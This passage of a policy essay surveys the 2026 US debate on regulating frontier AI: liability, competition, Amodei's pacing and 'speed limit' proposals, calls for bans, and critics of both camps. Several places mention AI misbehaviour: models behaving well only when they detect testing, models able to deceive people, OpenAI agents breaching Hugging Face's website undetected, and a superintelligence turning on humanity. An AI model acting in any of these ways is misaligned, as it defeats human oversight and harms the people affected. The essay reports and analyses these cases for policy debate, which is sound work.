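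Some of his support came from the left. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, wrote that companies releasing unsafe AI could face civil and even criminal cases. Sacks agreed with her, according to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), an account of his Bloomberg interview by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and critic of monopolies, objected that AI companies were asking for immunity from collusion laws, a regulator of their own and preemption of state laws. She wrote that all of these "untether AI regulation from the law".

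In a typical product-liability case, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Under strict liability, the maker then has to pay even if it was careful, whereas in a negligence case the injured person must also prove carelessness. Having to pay for harm gives companies a reason to prevent it. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million, so a company liable for all of it should be willing to spend up to $100 million to remove the risk. The company, which knows most about its model, chooses the precaution, so officials don't need to know which one works best.

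Courts have begun to apply the law in this way. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability claim go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The catastrophes that worry the safety-first side would look very different from this case, which involved one victim, one product and a record of their conversations.

What a company can expect to pay is

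p × q × min(L, A)

where p is the probability of the harm, q is the chance that a court holds the company responsible, L is the size of the harm, and A is what the company owns. The last term is whichever of L and A is smaller. Liability gives the right incentive only if q is close to 1 and A is at least as large as L.

Liability can give a firm too little reason to prevent harm larger than its assets. Suppose a company with $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is only $500 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on removing the risk, even though this would prevent $10 billion in expected harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". Compulsory insurance helps, but only up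 to the amount insurers will cover.

Harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack can be hard to trace, because a hacker can hide which model helped, use several models, or alter an open-weight one. Even if the victims identify the model, its developer can argue that the hacker caused the damage. If victims can prove their case only one time in ten, the incentive that liability gives developers to take care falls by nine tenths. American courts also generally reject product-liability claims for purely financial losses. The liability that Sacks says companies face for cyberattacks may therefore be small unless an attack injures people or damages property.

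Courts award money for a death because they have no better remedy, but the money does not restore the life. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest against the outcomes that people who warn of extinction most want to prevent.

Liability can even discourage caution. If a company looks for a danger in its model and finds one, it creates evidence that victims can use in court, so its lawyers may prefer that it not look. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that society relies heavily on developers to discover these risks, and calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

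Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is more hopeful about liability. He argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that it may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions. In a 2024 paper he proposed that when a small accident could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Companies would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe made it impossible to collect damages. His proposal addresses part of the problem, but it would change the law, while Sacks claims that existing law is enough.

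Sacks is right that government approval can weaken liability. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits under state law. A year later it ruled that federal approval of a drug's label does not, so Congress can require approval and keep liability if it writes the law to preserve lawsuits. The European Union is combining the two approaches. As Constantin notes, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. Its AI Act also places duties on the developers of the most capable models before any harm occurs.

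The administration has not consistently protected liability either. The Action Plan, which Sacks also signed, told officials to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations for "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". Product liability is mostly state law, so a broad federal ban on state AI rules could remove the lawsuits Sacks relies on. The companies do not regard the law as settled. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the two companies backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for catastrophes. Kupor and other officials also count on securities law, because companies whose outside auditors report to their boards take on serious legal obligations. But securities law mainly protects investors, who may profit from a product that harms other people.

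### Competition and concentrated power

Vance said in Paris that the loudest demands for regulation often came from companies that already led the market, and that governments should ask who would benefit. This is partly a charge of regulatory capture, but it is also an argument about power that applies even if the companies are sincere, because compliance can take a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. A $5 million compliance cost is 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 million and 0.1% for one that earns $5 billion. Vance's example was the EU's privacy law, which he said had led some smaller firms to block European users.

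Sacks calls the frontier a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and has accused them of wanting an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (Ossowski, 2026) likewise presents Trump as the defender of open competition against a slowdown led by the top firms. In June 2025, Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that the safe way to develop AI was in the open, and said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this.

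The administration sees open-weight models as part of the remedy. The Action Plan says that these models free startups from dependence on a single supplier, let organisations keep sensitive data private, and allow researchers to run experiments that are impossible with closed models. Andreessen's essay also called for open-source AI to spread freely. Advocates of this view worry about both the state and large firms. Vance warned of both "authoritarian censorship" and "massive players" who would use AI to control what people think. A government that can refuse a company a licence can also pressure it over its models' output, even if the licensing law was only about safety.

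However, the duopoly that Sacks describes arose without any federal licensing law. Training a frontier model takes scarce expertise and enormous computing power, which few companies can afford, so leaving the market alone does not guarantee competition. A race could increase concentration if the leading company's AI helps it pull further ahead. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms by applying rules only above a certain level of spending or computation.

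A capability is safest to spread widely when it helps defenders at least as much as attackers. That may be true in software, where a model that finds a flaw can also help fix it. It is less likely in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread. The argument from competition is therefore strong for most business software and for models well behind the frontier, but weak for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

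The government can also pressure companies without licensing them. The Action Plan directed agencies to buy frontier language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A company that wants federal contracts has to care about what officials consider objective. People who fear state control of AI have reason to worry about this rule too.

### Where official policy does impose rules

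"Let it rip" exaggerates the administration's position. Vance ended his speech by saying that not all safety concerns "go out the window", and he promised to keep adversaries from obtaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". The Action Plan also contains several rules and checks.

| Measure in the Action Plan | Whom it affects | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA and of the customers who place them | Research institutions that receive federal money | Condition of funding, with enforcement |
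| Tighter export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Manufacturers and exporters | Law |
| Neutrality of language models | Developers that sell to the government | Condition of contract |
| Tests of frontier models for help with cyberattacks and weapons | Developers that work with the government | Voluntary |
| Research on how models work and how to control them | Federal agencies and scientists | Public spending |

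*Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), identified six areas in which the plan would increase oversight and reduce risk. By October 2026 the Commerce Department had conducted voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight. Even Sacks told Bloomberg that standards for transparency and audits would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. He has questioned whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, meets that condition.

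The strictest of these safety measures would require federally funded institutions to order DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, because a person who wants to make a dangerous virus may need to buy genetic material. Officials wanted to enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The same officials thought frontier models might help people make biological weapons, but they proposed only voluntary tests for the models' developers.

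## The case for putting safety first

Dario Amodei argues for slowing down, but he shares the concern of those who argue for speed that delay can lead to deaths. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself has survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In his September essay, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he thinks that building the most capable models too fast could lead to far more deaths than delay.

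### Why check first

The safety-first side's argument has three premises: nobody can yet verify that a highly capable model will behave as its developer intends, a company that takes the time to find out falls behind its competitors, and some failures would be impossible to undo.

A Google DeepMind safety researcher who goes by Xerxes, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be almost 3 in 10,000, and a model handling 100 million requests a day would then fail nearly 30,000 times daily. Even that limit assumes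 that the tests resemble real use. A model that can detect testing might behave well only during tests, and more tests of the same kind would not expose the problem.

Amodei's request for an agreement among companies rests on the premise about competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The comparison is weaker if executives really believe that the race could kill them too. Their companies would then rather slow down as long as rivals did the same, but they have no way to check on those rivals, which is why Amodei calls outside evaluators the key step in his plan.

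If failure would be irreversible, even a small reduction in its probability can outweigh the deaths caused by delay. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 60 million deaths. The delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8 billion). If the delay led to 1 million deaths instead, the threshold would be one in 8,000.

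Someone who puts the danger at 10% can therefore support a delay even if they expect it to help only a little. But a delay that nobody uses to make AI safer would lead to deaths without reducing the danger, and one that lets a more careless developer take the lead could make a catastrophe more likely. People who argue for delay have to explain what the extra time is for and who else would slow down.

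### The employees' letter

The mildest proposal came from employees of the leading AI developers, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

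The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* described the signatories as asking for the ability to brake if necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter does not list the tools this would require, but any agreement to slow down would need a measure of how fast AI is advancing and a way to check what companies are running in their data centres. Building these could take years, which is a reason to start before anyone is sure they will be needed.

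akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list, counted 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The total had reached 1,224 by the next day. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. An early count that Mowshowitz reproduced put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These figures show that the worry reaches the top of the industry, but not how common it is, since people may have had many reasons for not signing.

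The careful wording attracted people who disagree about what should happen next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who goes by viemccoy signed but opposed stopping. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thought the letter was much too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed like that about its risk of collapse.

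In a September 2026 letter, the legislators who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to work together immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

### From testing to pacing

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. Until then he had largely agreed with the hands-off side that it was too early for detailed rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, explained that Anthropic had supported only disclosure laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take. The company had seen this problem in its own safety policy. When it wrote a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing.

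He changed his mind about the timing after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security. In the June essay he compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration:

- Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
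- The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, but not for any other reason.
- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

Limiting the government's power to four risks was partly a safeguard against political favouritism. The limit partly addresses the hands-off side's fear that officials would use licences to control models' output, although an official could still exaggerate a risk to punish a company.

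By September Amodei thought that testing was not enough and that companies should also slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, and studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these faults, and he argued that even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

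Amodei's September plan called for outside evaluators, an agreement among companies, and an effort by democratic governments to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to bank supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, but evaluators that a company invites in have no such power behind them. They can tell the public what they find if their contract allows it, but they cannot make the company act on it.

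Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went some way towards meeting this objection by proposing a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarised its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A new assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally |
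| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both release and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for outsiders like that of employees |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much stronger model can help to improve the next one |
| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security |

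The power to block training is the largest change from June, when Amodei wanted the government to be able to block only a model's release. A check before release comes too late to stop a model from doing harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

The idea of stopping development when a model fails a test is older than these essays. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Amodei added a call for a law that would require his own company to do so.

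### How the required wait would work

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Companies already use AI to write code and filter data. At the other extreme, a model could design and train its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks this may be possible soon and that no company should do it. He proposed a waiting period as a way to draw a line between these two uses of AI, in a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes at length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

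It would work like this:

1. A company finishes training a frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
2. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, the company may not use that model to make future frontier models more capable.
3. Its researchers can continue that work themselves and with older models, because the restriction covers only the new one.
4. The company and outside evaluators use the time to study the new model and fix what they find.
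5. If they need longer, a qualified government agency can extend the wait substantially.
6. When the wait ends, the model can help to build its successor. A new wait begins when the successor is ready.

The rule is milder than a ban on starting the next model. If a new model makes research s times faster, and the wait lasts w days, the next model arrives later by

w × (1 − 1/s)

provided that the company does not finish it before the wait is over. With a model that doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait therefore causes a 30-day delay.

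The delays add up with each new model. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model with today's tools, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. Four new models would take 120 + 60 + 30 + 15 = 225 days. In theory, the total would never reach 240 days, no matter how many models followed. Amodei wants to prevent this sort of runaway progress. The table shows how long the four models would take with different waits.

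| Wait after each model | If work on the next model stops during the wait | If it continues with older models, as the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 225 days | 225 days |
| 14 days | 267 days | 246 days |
| 60 days | 405 days | 300 days |
| 90 days | 495 days | 330 days |

In this example, a 60-day wait gains 75 days over four models, and a 90-day wait gains 105. The real figures depend on how much each model speeds up research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported a November finding by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is the effect of AI as a whole, so a single new model probably adds less. If it adds little, the wait has little downside but also little benefit. The wait matters most when AI speeds up research a lot, which is also when people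 have the least time to notice a problem.

Companies could get around the rule. A developer could train a series of slightly better models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also use a new model in secret, since outsiders cannot see what a company does with a model internally. Enforcing the wait would therefore require evaluators inside the company and an agency that can judge a whole series of models together.

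Anthropic began with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it may use that model for safety work but not for research to make future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said the company might lengthen it. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that over 100 staff were moving to safety work and that Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial".

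Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was appalled by how short the wait was. If it took six more generations to reach an AI that nobody could stop, he wrote, six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 more days. This is generous, because he assumed no progress happened during the waits. If each model doubled the speed of research, the formula gives at most 42 days. Amodei's reason for not waiting longer alone was that rivals would not do the same. Häggström rejected this, arguing that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

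### Bans and a full halt

Some people on the safety-first side think any plan that lets companies keep building stronger models is too weak. Amodei believes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the United States could manage without losing its lead over China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as it safely could.

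Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He and Lifland agree that the United States should not simply let China win. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI. If it takes a year or two, pacing AI development at home might be enough, but if it takes ten, only an international agreement could provide enough time.

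Other campaigners want a ban on developing superintelligence. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for one until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

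Alongside their proposed pause, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence under American law and punish violations with prison terms. Criminal penalties would change the incentives of executives who might treat a fine as a cost of doing business. But a prosecutor has to prove that someone broke a clearly defined rule, and nobody can measure whether a model is superintelligent until it exists, which would be too late. The law would therefore have to forbid something officials can measure earlier, such as training above a certain amount of computation, and this would also stop some harmless models. A pause on all advanced development avoids part of this problem because it covers far more than superintelligence.

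Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers do not design a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read from the numbers what it will try to achieve.
2. The goals that emerge will only loosely match what the developers rewarded. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for having children, for example, but people invented contraception.
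3. A superintelligence with goals of its own would have little reason to keep humans alive, and would want the energy and materials that people depend on.
4. It would win any conflict with humanity. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again.

They conclude that all countries must stop together, because it does not matter who builds the machine. They want an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor powerful computer chips. They suggest that owning more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, a tiny fraction of what a frontier company uses, should require supervision. Governments would have to enforce the treaty, by destroying a data centre if necessary, even against countries that had not signed it.

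The argument shows more clearly than Amodei's why ordinary trial and error might fail. Its weakest part is the move from the second step to the third. Being unable to predict what goals training will produce is a reason to fear a bad outcome, but it doesn't show that almost every outcome would be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that so few possible goals are compatible with human survival that developers would be unlikely to produce one by chance. People who think developers can do better than chance tend to prefer pacing AI development to halting it.

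### The quarrel over Anthropic

Safety-first advocates also disagree about whether to work for companies that build frontier models. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead.

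On 8 October, weeks after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Yoshua Bengio published an appeal headed "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Amodei's account of Anthropic's influence gives Bengio some support, despite the obvious objection that the least cautious people would stay behind. Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If companies respond to losing recruits, they should also respond to losing employees.

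On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers had counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

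Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in the second part of his essay, twelve days after the statement appeared. He wrote that the strategy's purpose was to show that responsible practices were possible and to make rivals copy them, which is easier for a company in the lead. He admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but denied that the strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This pledge is weaker than the promise Anthropic dropped, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe and not on whether its safety measures are ready.

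Bloggers and researchers were meanwhile arguing about a policy called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander opposed it. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he ranked a mutual pause that included governments first, and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. If both failed, he wanted those companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that Alexander's fallback amounted to the same thing as an open race for dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys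 build dangerous AI as fast as they can.

Alexander's fallback works only if the lead is long enough to be useful. A company that is three months ahead can spend at most three months on safety before a rival catches up. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, estimated that Anthropic would end up with less than a month. It also granted that Anthropic had probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success gives the company influence over policy.

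In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposed a less drastic way for one frontier company to stop alone. It would halt its work on capabilities, move the staff to safety research and products, and invite its rivals to do the same. If they refused, it could resume training. The company would lose some of its lead, but it would learn whether its rivals were willing to stop. Irving warned that deciding whether to resume would be hard, because the company would have to judge its rivals' intentions from ambiguous evidence.

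## Positions that fit neither label

In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) defined accelerationists as people who want even highly capable models deployed quickly, and doomers as people who demand extensive testing first. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called this "a false choice". He fits both definitions himself, because he wants AI to spread quickly and widely but also wants Congress to require the government to vet the most capable models before release.

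Other people fit the labels even less well. Some fear catastrophe but distrust the companies that warn of it, some want strict rules for reasons unrelated to extinction, and some want faster development of a particular kind of technology.

### The populist right

In April 2025 Hausenloy described two groups of right-wing populists who were wary of AI. Religious traditionalists objected to Silicon Valley building "machine gods", which they saw as a modern Tower of Babel. Workers who had lost out from globalisation feared they would lose out again from automation. He predicted that both groups would become more comfortable with government intervention as AI improved.

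Thirteen months later, more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). The best known was Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser. The signatories wrote that America had not become great by "allowing unelected elites to experiment on the public", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

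At a Washington conference in September, Bannon accused AI executives of wanting to "socialize all the risk with the American people" and keep the gains, as Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*. He spoke straight after Bernie Sanders and praised the senator's summary of the dangers. But Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, whereas Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic rules, according to Curi (2026) in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

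Humans First, the group behind the letter to Trump, has also crossed party lines. In March it brought together Trump supporters and a veteran of the left-wing Sunrise Movement at a meeting in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a conservative organisation, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Although the Examiner's headline traced the campaign to effective altruists, its populism doesn't seem to come from them. Few effective altruists would have written such a platform, and Hausenloy had found the same hostility to AI among populists a year earlier.

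Bannon wants Trump to act by executive order rather than wait for Congress. But Trump has called the fears a hoax, and Frazier argues that no existing law lets a president require vetting before release, citing the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President Truman could not seize steel mills during a labour dispute.

Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The bill covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" shows how populists combine worries that other people keep apart. The list includes loss of human control, deception by an AI, and significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets".

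The bill is milder than the system of permission Reason describes. Developers would have to take part in tests run by the Energy Department and hand over code, training data or the model itself on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. But a developer that complied could release its model even if the model did badly in the tests. Stronger powers might come later, because the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and draw up options that include nationalisation.

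In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 30 September, the day after Trump signed his voluntary accord with the companies, Hawley called for new rules at a Senate hearing. This put him at odds with much of his party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). With another Democrat, Chris Murphy, he has also proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

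### Security officials and dangerous models

Security officials tend to focus on who can get hold of a model. Someone with this focus can want American companies to move as fast as possible and still want to keep a particular model from the public.

Hausenloy divided the security hawks around Trump into two groups, and the hawks as a whole included people at both ends of the argument about speed. Those who wanted to "accelerate America" would remove regulations and speed up construction, and the keenest would start a government project to build superintelligence. Those who wanted to obstruct China would test models for security risks, keep their parameters secret and restrict exports. The most extreme of these would hold back American superintelligence in exchange for an agreement that inspectors could verify. According to Hausenloy, the more officials feared AI itself, the more they leaned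 towards obstruction.

The case for restricting particular models became stronger in the spring of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found that even an unskilled attacker could use Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to carry out extensive cyberattacks. Frazier paired this finding with evidence that defenders were unprepared. The Defense Department's inspector general had reported that the Navy made "minimal progress" in fixing its weaknesses, and private owners control roughly 50–85% of critical infrastructure, depending on the sector. Many of these owners use old systems that nobody can update.

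If the danger comes from a gap between attackers and defenders, a delay is useful only while defenders are closing that gap, so Frazier wants any vetting law to have an expiry date and regular reviews. This argument doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. It also does little to address the fear that a model could escape its developer's control before release.

### Researchers of present harms

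Timnit Gebru became known for measuring faults in systems already in use. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini found that commercial programs for classifying faces by sex made errors on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but on no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. After the open letter of March 2023 asking for a pause, Gebru and three co-authors replied that its signatories were worrying about imaginary minds. The four wanted regulators to make companies document their training data and to deal with harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and copying people's work without consent.

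Gebru also objects to the goal of building AGI. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she argued that engineers make a system safe by defining its purpose and testing it for that use. She thinks nobody can do this for a machine that is supposed to do everything, so companies should build tools with limited purposes. Her argument is similar to the safety-first argument that developers cannot verify what a frontier model will do, but she does not rely on any forecast of superintelligence.

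In the same paper, Gebru and Torres grouped doomers and accelerationists together. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traced them to 20th-century eugenics. They argued that both camps believe machine intelligence is coming and differ mainly over whether it will bring utopia or extinction. The comparison has some merit. Prospect described accelerationists as arguing that we owe it to future generations to speed up AI research, and people who warn of extinction also appeal to future generations. But the history of an idea doesn't show whether it is true, and many people who now fear a catastrophe, including Bannon, have no connection with these movements.

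The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objects on more political grounds. It argues that talk of extinction in 2023 drew attention away from existing harms and from laws officials could already enforce. It also argues that interest in extinction brought governments closer to the industry, because most of the resulting work was voluntary and led by companies. The US AI Safety Institute, for example, worked on testing with Anthropic and Scale AI. Kamala Harris, then vice president, made a related point in November 2023, saying that some people already experienced AI's harms as existential.

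The objection about attention is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023. At the conference where Bannon and Sanders spoke, two parents described their children's conversations with chatbots before the children killed themselves, and other speakers discussed bias against women and automated weapons. Fear of catastrophe had helped draw the audience, but the conference still covered these other subjects. The objection about industry influence has weakened less, since federal testing of frontier models is still voluntary.

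### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They think AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet, but they also think people will be able to control it as they control other technologies. They reject both the hope and the fear of a superintelligence that acts like a separate species.

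Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on separating three stages: researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. The first stage can move very fast, but the last usually takes decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and think it will give societies time to adapt.

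They also doubt that anyone can make a model safe in isolation. A request for a polite business email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, so the better defence is a filter in the victim's inbox. They therefore prefer resilience to nonproliferation, their term for attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. Licensing, they argue, would leave the economy dependent on a few companies' models, and a flaw in one of them could do damage everywhere at once. Resilience means reporting accidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences outside the model.

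Slow adoption protects people only if attackers are slow too. A hospital may need years to replace its computers, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out. Frazier's evidence that defenders are unprepared therefore makes Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that adoption is slow a reason to delay some releases. They could reply that the hospital needs better security whether or not a particular model is delayed. That is true, but a delay might give the hospital time to improve its security.

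The essay predicted that familiar methods, such as monitoring and limiting a program's access, would keep AI under control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no one detected the breach while it was happening. It can be read as an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies, but it still counts against the assumption that companies will apply those remedies in time.

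### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin answered Marc Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with the essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology had done immense good and that delaying it was harmful, but he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. He called his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "democratic".

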